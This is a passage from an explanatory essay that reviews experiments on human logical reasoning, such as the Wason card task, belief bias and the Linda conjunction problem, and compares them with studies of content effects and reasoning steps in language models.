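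The sweating is ambiguous too. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still learned to prefer the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them. Their sweat may have reflected how much money was at stake rather than a warning to stay away. The gambling task therefore gives the hypothesis only weak support. The patients' troubles in ordinary life are better evidence that this part of the brain matters for decisions, but they don't show that the patients have trouble because they lack a feeling in the body.

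### Emotions as limits on attention

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed a more general role for emotion in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), with the frame problem in mind. Logic doesn't determine which facts to attend to or which inferences to draw. He argued that emotions do this by making some facts and questions stand out and keeping others out of mind for a while. Someone frightened by a crash downstairs at night listens for footsteps and thinks about the way out. They don't have to consider the wallpaper and reject it as irrelevant, as Dennett's third robot would.

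Fear has to arise in the right situations to be useful, so something must already have detected the danger. De Sousa answered that people learn their emotions from typical scenes, starting in childhood, and later respond to situations that resemble them. This avoids a regress, as other trained responses do. It also means an emotion can misfire when a new situation only looks like an old one.

Emotions can distort beliefs as well as select them. Expected utility theory treats an outcome's probability and its value as separate quantities, but Thagard (2021), in *How Rationality is Bounded by the Brain*, argues that the brain does not keep them separate. Some people want a job so badly that they become sure they will get it. Others are so afraid that a mole is cancerous that they conclude it must be. Shakespeare's Othello has very little evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but his fear keeps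 him thinking about it and stops him from considering other explanations. This fits de Sousa's account rather well, since Othello's jealousy does limit what he considers, though to the wrong things.

Thagard still thinks the mixture of thought and emotion is mostly useful, because it keeps thinking tied to a person's goals. This seems plausible for human brains, but other reasoners may not need to work the same way. A machine might keep its estimates of probability and value separate more easily than people can.

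### Where goals come from

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that someone could notice every relevant fact, draw every correct conclusion, and still have no reason to do anything. Knowing that a bridge has collapsed makes a driver stop only if the driver wants to avoid falling into the river. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Philosophers who follow Kant hold instead that reason by itself rules out some goals, such as those that involve treating people merely as tools. Even if they are right, many goals remain, and the rules of valid inference don't select any of them, so an agent that cares only about teaspoons has made no logical mistake.

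Hume's "passions" include calm desires as well as strong feelings. The calm ones, such as a general wish for one's own good, are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling", and people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. Damasio likewise allowed somatic markers to influence a choice without the person being aware of them. So the two thinkers most often cited for the claim that reasoning needs feeling both leave room for something unfelt to play that role.

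A reasoner with limited time needs a way to treat some things as more important than others, and a machine can have one. A traditional chess program might score a queen as worth nine pawns and use such scores to decide which lines of play to examine further. It gives up the queen only for something that scores higher, and we don't need to assume that it fears the loss to explain this. Attention in a language model similarly gives some parts of the input more weight than others, and training can reward a model for results that its developers want.

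Jaeger and colleagues would object that these priorities come from outside the machine. But an accountant who works towards an employer's goals can still tell which receipts matter. The accountant also has goals of their own, such as getting paid, and most current machines may have nothing comparable. That difference is real, but goals can guide a search whoever they belong to. Whether a machine could also feel anything depends on what consciousness requires.

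Damasio's patient shows that a lack of feeling can even help. Shortly before the conversation about the appointment, he had driven to the laboratory on icy roads. A driver ahead of him skidded, braked in panic and slid into a ditch. The patient crossed the same patch of ice calmly, without braking. He knew the rule for driving on ice, and it was clearly the rule that mattered there.

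## What experiments show about human logical reasoning

In experiments on logic, the experimenter supplies the premises and asks only what follows from them, so people have to do little to work out what is relevant. Only the form of the argument should matter, but people's answers also depend on what the argument is about. Psychologists call this a *content effect*. They disagree about whether it shows that people are bad at logic or that they are doing something else that may be sensible.

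### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test, the selection task, in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants pick the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

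The answer is the D and the 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 would break the rule. The 3 can't break it, whatever is on its back. Most people pick the D alone, or the D and the 3.

*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. Some used letters and numbers, others everyday facts, such as how people travel to different places, and others social rules, such as a rule that beer drinkers must be over 19. In the drinking version, the correct choices are the beer drinker and the person who is too young.

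| Cards chosen | Letters and numbers | Everyday facts | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, or its equivalent | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

These percentages leave out everyone who made a less common choice, so they overstate how many people solve the task. In one experiment that recorded every choice, only about 6% of 351 people picked exactly the D and the 7.

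Richard Griggs and James Cox tested the drinking rule in 1982, and 75% of their participants got it right, according to Nautilus. People do not always do this well when the subject is realistic. British participants had done well with a rule about postage, at a time when unsealed letters were cheaper to send. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* notes that Griggs and Cox could not reproduce this result with Americans.

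The drinking version is also a different task. Participants take the rule for granted and look for people who might be breaking it, whereas in the letter version they have to find out whether the rule is true.

### Cheap cigarettes

Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive, and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes, the inexpensive ones, are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It is obviously true that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this does not follow from the premises, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette.

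*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) used arguments like these to test the effects of validity and believability separately. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises changes which of the two conclusions follows, so the same two conclusions can be used for all four combinations of validity and believability. In three experiments, 120 students judged such arguments, most of them in short prose passages. Averaged over all the students, the acceptance rates were:

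| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Validity and belief both had a large effect on whether people accepted an argument. Belief changed acceptance by 61 percentage points for invalid arguments and by 33 for valid ones. In *Human Reasoning*, Over and Evans (2024) report that later studies have found this pattern many times.

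The students might have misread the premises. For example, people often take "all A are B" to mean that all B are also A. Evans and his colleagues therefore used only "no" and "some" premises, which mean the same when reversed. For the third experiment, they also rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

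In the third experiment, each of 32 students judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Sixteen students accepted one argument and 16 rejected it. Nine of the first group and eight of the second accepted the other argument. A student's answer to one problem was therefore almost no help in predicting the answer to the other, so the results don't divide people into those who use logic and those who follow their beliefs.

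### When the library might be closed

The psychologist Ruth Byrne showed in 1989 that people will even give up modus ponens. Her participants read that a student has an essay to write, and that if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. Nearly all concluded that she would. Other participants also read that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library, and only 38% of them drew the same conclusion.

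In classical logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion, so by that standard most of the second group were wrong. But people hardly change their answers when the extra premise is instead that if she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library. The two extra premises have the same form, but a textbook is another reason to go to the library, while the library's opening hours might stop her.

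*Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, by Cariani and Rips, reviews later experiments in which about half of the participants accepted the conclusion when given a premise like the one about opening hours. Neth and Beller found a similar effect in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning* (1999), using an example about a visitor to New York and a museum that might be shut.

Doubting the conclusion seems reasonable. People may hear the original premise as a default, like the ones AI researchers used for the frame problem. Cariani and Rips instead treat modus ponens as valid and argue that mentioning the library's hours makes people consider situations they had been ignoring, including some in which the library is shut. The claim that an essay always means a late night in the library is false in those situations, so people no longer accept the premise.

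### Linda and the dice

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested a rule of probability that follows directly from logic:

$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(B)$

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this the *conjunction fallacy*. They thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda.

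The students may have judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller" because they took the second statement to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To make that reading less likely, Tversky and Kahneman had other students rate the two statements on a scale, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The figure was 57% when the plain statement was changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". When students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the conjunction.

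Another of their tests didn't describe a person or mention probability. Players chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of the people playing for real money chose the longer one, presumably because the extra green makes it look more typical of the die.

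Small changes in wording can also reduce errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. This fell to 25% when the question was how many men out of 100, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many were over 55.

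The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does. He and Kahneman tested this in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but disagreed about what the mixed results meant. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people, each of whom made only one estimate about Linda. One group estimated that, on average, 9.9 out of 100 people like her were bank tellers, while another estimated that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and *are* feminists" made no real difference. The effect did not appear for James, the son of bohemian parents, since people estimated that 18.4 were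 Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists. The effect with Linda is therefore genuine, but it doesn't appear with every description.

### Rules, possibilities and quick answers

The psychologists Lance Rips and Martin Braine held that the mind has built-in rules of logic, which include modus ponens but not modus tollens, the step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". To take that step, a person has to suppose P, derive Q, notice the contradiction and give up P. This would explain why nearly everyone accepts modus ponens in abstract problems but only about 60% accept modus tollens.

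Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason with mental models, which are imagined possibilities that fit the premises, instead of such rules. In his theory, people accept a conclusion if they find no counterexample. On hearing "if P then Q", they first imagine P and Q together. That is enough for modus ponens, but for modus tollens they also have to imagine cases without P. Both theories therefore predict that modus tollens is harder, so its difficulty isn't evidence for one over the other.

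Mental models explain belief bias more easily than mental rules do. Someone who already thinks that some addictive things are not cigarettes has little reason to imagine a world where all addictive things are cigarettes. Byrne took her library experiment as evidence against a built-in rule for modus ponens. But supporters of rules can answer that people stop applying the rule because they have begun to doubt its premise.

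Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich explain the errors by distinguishing fast, intuitive processing from slower processing that relies on *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A believable conclusion quickly feels right, but checking it takes effort. The students' spoken explanations fit this account fairly well. Those who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned the premises more often than those who rejected it. Explanations can be rationalisations, though, so they don't prove that these students reasoned from the premises.

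*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, compares two explanations of belief bias. People might check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, or they might misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. This suggests that people often notice some conflict even when they answer wrongly.

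Some researchers concluded that people have quick intuitions about logic, partly because people seemed to like statements more when they followed logically from the preceding ones. Five experiments in *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?* reproduced that effect, but it disappeared when the experimenters controlled for surface features of the arguments. People may have been responding to the wording rather than to validity.

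### Which card is worth turning over?

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choices in Wason's task are reasonable if people treat the four cards as a sample from a larger world. People then want the cards that are likely to reduce their uncertainty the most. The expected *information gain* from a card is

$G = H_0 - \sum_o P(o) \, H_o$

where $H_0$ is the person's uncertainty before turning the card, measured in bits, $P(o)$ is the probability of finding $o$ on the back, and $H_o$ is the uncertainty that would remain.

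For example, 10% of the guests at a party ate the fish and 20% are ill. The host thinks it equally likely that everyone who ate the fish is ill and that the fish had nothing to do with it, which is one bit of uncertainty. Asking a guest who ate the fish whether they are ill reduces this uncertainty by 0.61 bits on average. Asking an ill guest what they ate reduces it by 0.15 bits, asking a healthy guest what they ate by 0.05, and asking a guest who didn't eat the fish whether they are ill by 0.01. Asking a healthy guest helps little because few guests ate the fish.

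These guests correspond to the D, the 3, the 7 and the other letter. In the experiment with 351 people, 69%, 49%, 26% and 19% chose those cards, so the order is the same. The theory predicts a different order when eating the fish and being ill are both common. If 80% of the guests had eaten the fish and 90% were ill, the healthy guest would be worth 0.61 bits and the ill guest 0.01. Experiments that varied how common things were have had mixed results. Another problem for the theory is that Wason asked people only about the four cards, and turning over the 3 can't help answer that question.

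Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of this task and tried to eliminate some of them. They simulated each experiment 10,000 times, assuming that people decide on each card separately. The combinations of cards that people actually chose were more predictable than the simulated ones, which rules out theories that make this assumption. Only two of the remaining theories predicted how often people choose each combination. The better one, from 1970, holds that people look for cards that fit the rule unless they realise that they should look for cards that break it. Johnson-Laird helped to devise that theory and to write the comparison, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat it.

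Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. They argued that people are lazy when defending their own views but more careful when judging other people's arguments. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that only 9% of students solved the abstract card task alone, while 15 of 20 groups of five or six students did. If 9% of people can solve it alone, only about 40% of such groups should include one of them, so the groups were not just copying their best member. Charness, Karni and Levin similarly found fewer errors on the Linda problem when participants could consult each other (*On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, 2009). Discussion clearly helps, though this doesn't show that reasoning evolved for it.

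### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show that ordinary people are incompetent at logic. He relied on a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what someone is able to do, and *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. For example, a fluent speaker may lose track of a long sentence but still know the grammar.

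Cohen thought that a rule of reasoning can only be justified by ordinary people's considered intuitions about what follows from what. He argued that a theory of human reasoning competence would have to rest on the same intuitions, so that competence must match the rules. On his view, any error must come from haste, distraction, ignorance or an experimenter who applied the wrong rules.

The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that people can reflect carefully and still endorse bad rules. Many gamblers think tails is more likely after a run of heads, and some would defend this as a principle. If considered intuitions were enough to justify a rule, this one would be justified for them. Edward Stein argued in 1996 that the comparison with grammar also fails. Nothing outside a community of speakers makes their grammar correct, but reasoning can lead a whole community to false beliefs. A good standard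 of reasoning may also draw on probability theory and science, so it can differ from what untrained people find intuitive.

These replies seem right, so Cohen's argument does not rule out incompetence. The distinction between competence and performance is still useful, because a wrong answer can have many causes. An error is more likely to be one of performance if it goes away when people have more time or a better reason to concentrate. This test isn't perfect, because a hint may teach people something they didn't know, and a memory limit can cause the same error every time.

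Another possibility is that people solve a different problem from the one the experimenter scores. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer points out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and a feminist bank teller makes a more plausible story about Linda. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen argue that people have to settle on an interpretation before they can reason. In Wason's task, they may wonder whether the rule can have exceptions, or whether they would still need to turn over the 7 if the D had already broken the rule. Neither question arises in the bar version, because each drinker either has broken the rule or hasn't.

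Like Heymans's defence of people who commit fallacies, this explanation needs independent evidence. Some evidence supports it. After accepting that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, one of Tversky and Kahneman's participants explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Other evidence counts against it. Doctors judged a pair of symptoms more probable than one of the two alone in 91% of cases on average. Of the 62 doctors who answered a question about how they had read the list, 60 said they had not assumed that a patient with one symptom had no others. The gamble with the coloured die is also hard to explain as a misunderstanding of "probable".

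### Ability and training

Over and Evans report that people with higher general intelligence usually do better at reasoning problems. This suggests that "wrong" answers don't come only from choosing another reasonable interpretation, since more intelligent people should then give them about as often as anyone else. In a 2010 experiment, Evans and colleagues told some people to assume the premises and judge what followed, and only those of lower ability showed belief bias. When others rated how far they believed the conclusion, beliefs affected people of higher and lower ability alike. The more able people could apparently set their beliefs aside and did so when asked.

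Still, more able people may just be better at guessing what a psychologist wants. They also accept fewer valid modus tollens arguments in abstract problems, so greater ability does not always bring people closer to classical logic.

Training has similarly uneven effects. On the rating version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses committed the fallacy, compared with 82% of untrained undergraduates. But when each student saw either the conjunction or its parts, but not both, those with advanced training made the same kind of judgment as beginners. They had apparently learned to notice a conflict between their ratings and resolve it correctly, but their impression of Linda hadn't changed.

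Patricia Cheng and colleagues found in 1986 that a university course in logic hardly improved students' performance on Wason's task, but teaching the logical rule together with worked examples did help. The students seem to have had trouble recognising when the rule applied, which is a problem of relevance as much as of logic.

### Replacing words with letters

Most people can partly separate an argument's form from its content, since they accept valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not they believe the conclusion. They do this better with clear instructions, practice and other people to argue with. Content still has some influence even in mathematics. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that the examples people know affect their mathematical deductions.

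Replacing the words in an argument with letters can make people's reasoning worse, because it removes the knowledge that would have suggested a counterexample along with any distracting beliefs. Over and Evans give the argument that some scientists are astronomers and all psychologists are scientists, so some psychologists are astronomers. It is clearly invalid, but people are more likely to accept than reject it when it is about A, B and C. In a study of every type of abstract syllogism, people accepted about 72% of the valid conclusions and 45% of those that were consistent with the premises but didn't follow from them.

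Letters help much more when they come with a method. In Boole's algebra, $a$ can stand for addictive things, $i$ for inexpensive things and $c$ for cigarettes, with 0 for the empty class and 1 for everything. "No addictive things are inexpensive" becomes $ai = 0$, and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" becomes $ci \neq 0$. Every cheap cigarette is either addictive or not, so

$ci = cia + ci(1 - a)$

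Since $ai = 0$, the term $cia$ is 0, and therefore $ci(1 - a) \neq 0$, which means that some cigarettes are not addictive. People can reach this conclusion without imagining an expensive cigarette or setting aside what they know about nicotine, but they have to translate the sentences correctly and suspect that their first answer needs checking.

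## What experiments show about reasoning in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up people's mistakes in logic. To find out, researchers have given models the kinds of problems that psychologists give to people. Many models show content effects too, but the effects vary a lot in size between models and usually shrink when a model writes out steps before it answers.

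### Labradors, dogs and canines

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models with 1,280 syllogisms. The syllogisms covered all 64 possible pairs of premise forms, filled in with sets of words such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half of the conclusions were true in the real world and half were false. For example, "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" imply the false conclusion that some dogs are cats. "No dogs are cats" and "no canines are cats" do not imply the true conclusion that some dogs are canines.

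The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is small by current standards. In one condition they had to reply with only "valid" or "invalid". In the other they wrote out steps first. Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the right verdict this often:

| | One-word answer | Written steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% |
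| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% |

To measure the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues take the model's accuracy when plausibility points to the right verdict and subtract its accuracy when plausibility points to the wrong one. They do this separately for valid and invalid arguments and average the two results:

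$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})]$

A model that ignored plausibility would score 0, and one that judged by nothing else would score 1. For one-word answers, Qwen2.5-32B scores

$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1.000 - 0.609) + (0.980 - 0.675)] = 0.348$

With written steps, the content effect drops to 0.096. It drops in nine of the ten models. The exception, Qwen3-32B, had an effect of only 0.06 without them.

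On the same measure, the students who judged arguments about cheap cigarettes in 1983 would score 0.47, higher than any of the ten models. Belief changed the students' answers about twice as much for invalid arguments as for valid ones. In nine of the models it mattered more for valid arguments, and in the tenth it mattered equally for both, so the models had not simply copied the human bias. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 29% of valid arguments with a false one.

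### Two directions inside the network

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause. They recorded the list of numbers that each layer of the network produced just before the model gave its verdict. They then averaged the lists for the arguments the model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}$

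One can think of the result as a direction from "invalid" towards "valid". The researchers used the same method to find a direction for plausibility, asking the model whether single statements were true.

The two directions were quite similar. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, their similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely. As a check, they also compared the validity direction with those for two unrelated distinctions, harmless versus harmful requests and broader versus narrower terms. Those scores were between −0.17 and 0.13.

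The researchers next altered the numbers while a model was judging validity. They added or subtracted its *plausibility* direction, whichever should push the model away from its original verdict. In nine of the ten models, this change at the right layer reversed more than three-quarters of the verdicts. The validity direction could likewise change what a model called true. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so the shared direction might partly represent a general "yes". But the direction for "harmless", also a word of approval, was not similar, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

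The researchers then tried to remove the bias by adding the difference between the model's average state when judging validity and its average state when judging truth. At the layer where this worked best, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they no longer depended much on plausibility. A low content effect therefore doesn't show that a model is good at logic, since a program that answered at random would have no content effect.

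It is less clear why the directions are similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so models are trained on few examples where validity and truth differ. They did not test this. Written reasoning steps removed most of the bias but left the two directions about as similar as before. The steps seem to improve the model's verdicts without separating validity from truth.

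### A pattern said to be the opposite of ours

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) reports that models do well at formal logic but struggle to judge plausibility, which would be the reverse of the human pattern. The 14 models tested averaged 81.7% on validity and 56.2% on believability.

But the researchers asked the models only whether each conclusion followed, then scored the same answers again as if they were judgments of believability. Validity and believability agreed in 82 of the 160 arguments, so a perfect judge of validity would score 51% on believability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored 99.6% on validity and 51.7% on believability. It ignored believability, as instructed, so the experiment does not show whether it could have judged believability if asked.

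Poddar and colleagues also found ordinary belief bias in 12 of the 14 models. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. This figure also has a problem, because the two groups of arguments contained different proportions of valid ones. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agreed were invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflicted were valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would be right about 78% of the first group and 26% of the second, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. The model with the largest reported bias, Llama 3.2 3B at 47 points, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" could explain most of its score. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by comparing valid arguments only with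 other valid ones, and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones.

The most useful part of the study tested consistency. Each of 40 arguments came in four versions, some with the premises in a different order and some with nonsense words, as in "all blargs are zimons". The four most accurate models gave all four versions the same verdict for at least 95% of the arguments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 99%. Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 52%. GPT-OSS-20B was one of the four most accurate models, though it is much smaller than several models that did worse.

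### Cards and number sequences

People find Wason's card task much easier when the rule is about what someone must do. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 80 such rules, including one requiring a nurse to wear gloves if blood is spilled, and 80 arbitrary rules about things such as numbers and letters. All nine did better on the rules about duties, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Without worked examples, Qwen3-14B solved 97.5% of the problems about duties and 52.5% of the others.

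This resembles the human result, but the better models did far better than people on the arbitrary rules. Fewer than 10% of people usually get these right, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 70% of them. The rules about duties also had more familiar subject matter. It makes sense for a nurse to wear gloves around blood, but nothing connects odd numbers with capital letters. The models could therefore have done better on the duty rules because the subject matter was familiar, not because the rules described duties.

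The models' mistakes often came from picking whatever the rule mentioned, a tendency that psychologists call *matching bias* and that people show too. If the rule says that a nurse must *not* wear gloves, the card that could reveal a violation shows gloves, which the rule mentions. If the nurse must wear gloves, that card shows bare hands, which the rule doesn't mention. On duty rules, Llama 3.3 70B always picked the violating card when the rule mentioned what was on it, but only 47.5% of the time when the rule didn't.

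Wason had used another puzzle in 1960, in which people had to discover a rule. The experimenter told them that 2, 4, 6 fitted the rule, then they proposed other sets of three numbers and were told whether those fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses that the numbers must go up by two and tests 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and learn little. Testing 1, 2, 10 would show that the guess was too narrow. Six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 found it in the end.

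In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models play a similar game with various hidden rules and up to 45 turns. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the weakest model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models usually tested numbers that fitted their current guess, and those that did this less tended to succeed more often.

That correlation doesn't explain why writing out reasoning helps. When Qwen3-32B did so, its success rose from 33% to 41%, but it made only 14 tests that contradicted its guess for every 100 that fitted, down from 50. Telling it to try numbers with an opposite property raised its success further, to 61%. Testing numbers that fit a guess can also disprove it, because some of them can get the answer "no" if the real rule is narrower than the guess.

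### A familiar question and an unfamiliar one

A model may get a famous problem right because the problem was in its training data. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found a case of this in Jev, a model built by the company TypeSafe to make fast decisions for other software. Jev chooses from a list of answers and gives each one a probability, rather than writing text.

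Jev chose the right answer in all 500 responses to the original type of conjunction problem, like the one about Linda the bank teller. The researchers then adapted the problem but kept its structure. Jev still had to compare the probability that a person had a certain job with the probability that the person had that job and belonged to an activist group. It chose the wrong answer in all 500 responses to this version, with an average confidence of about 95%.

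They then tried 30 more conjunction problems, again collecting 500 responses to each. Jev broke the rule in 54% of the responses. It was always wrong on nine problems and always right on eleven. The order of the answers also mattered, and on two problems changing it took Jev from always wrong to always right.

The 15,000 responses are weaker evidence than they seem, because Jev usually gave the same answer when asked the same question again. The sample is effectively 30 problems, which the researchers designed to vary in subject, wording, grammar and language. The figure of 54% would probably change with a different set. Still, failure on even one adapted problem is enough to show that success on the original didn't carry over.

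*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which familiar material can inflate a model's score. The model may have seen the test question and recall the answer, or it may have seen so many similar questions that it can complete the pattern. Similarly, a person may have to think hard about the fourth problem of a certain type but find the ten-thousandth routine. The Linda problem has been in textbooks for decades, so a model could answer it correctly either by applying the conjunction rule or by recognising the problem.

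Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish that Jev memorised the original. Simple familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Jev also got three adapted riddles right every time, including one that seems to turn a question about overtaking in a running race into one about cycling. People's errors also depend on a problem's details, since they make the conjunction mistake about Linda but not about James, the bohemians' son.

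The wording of a question can also shift a model's probabilities while barely changing the answers it chooses. People are often more willing to gamble when a choice is described as losses instead of gains. In the classic experiment, this cut the share choosing the safe option from 72% to 22%. Jev's share fell only from 100% to 97%, but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points on average. That could change the outcome if other software acts on those probabilities.

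None of this generalises to AI as a whole, because Jev is a specialised model that answers quickly and cannot first write out reasoning steps such as "every feminist bank teller is a bank teller".

### Stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The leading models can do far more difficult reasoning. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A content effect in a model with 7 billion parameters is poor evidence about the leading models.

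LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, report that the most capable models now score close to the maximum on ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. To study mistakes, they chose two open models that still made them and compared these with more than 1,700 people. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81% of the puzzles, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 72% when set to high effort. People solved about 60% on a single attempt.

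The researchers started with a short program that solved each puzzle correctly and had a language model edit it until it produced the wrong answer that a person or model had given. This worked for about half of the errors. In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the least common one, which should turn red. A common human mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. People and models both tended to settle for rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples, as a satisficer would.

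But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. How hard people found a puzzle only weakly predicted how hard a model would find it, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.34. The correlations between models, including one model at different levels of effort, were 0.49 to 0.82. So people and models can make similar kinds of mistake without thinking in similar ways.

More capable models are also sometimes more like people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about beliefs, such as forecasting, and about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Larger and newer models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so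 for only one. The researchers suspect that the more human preferences come from training on people's ratings of answers, but they didn't test this.

### Are the written steps the reasoning?

Modern models often write thousands of words before they answer. Calling this text their reasoning could mean that writing it helps them reach the answer, or that it accurately describes how they reached it. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

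A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in a row before producing the next piece of a word. Nwadike and colleagues argue that it therefore can't carry out an arbitrarily long search in one go. If it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, it can continue for as long as the problem requires, as people do when they multiply long numbers on paper. The argument fits the finding that written steps greatly improve judgments about syllogisms.

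The content of reasoning steps can matter less than one would expect. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 experiment in which models could solve a task if they produced meaningless filler instead of steps, but not if they had to answer immediately. The filler apparently helped only by letting the network do more computation.

A model can also use some of its computation for repeated attempts. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a test in which a model skipped its usual written thinking and produced several candidate proofs for each problem. A problem counted as solved if a proof checker accepted any of them. The model solved 36.4% of the problems in MiniF2F, a theorem-proving benchmark, compared with 34.8% for one attempt with full thinking, and used about a quarter as much text. Written thinking can still be useful, since most questions don't come with a reliable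 checker.

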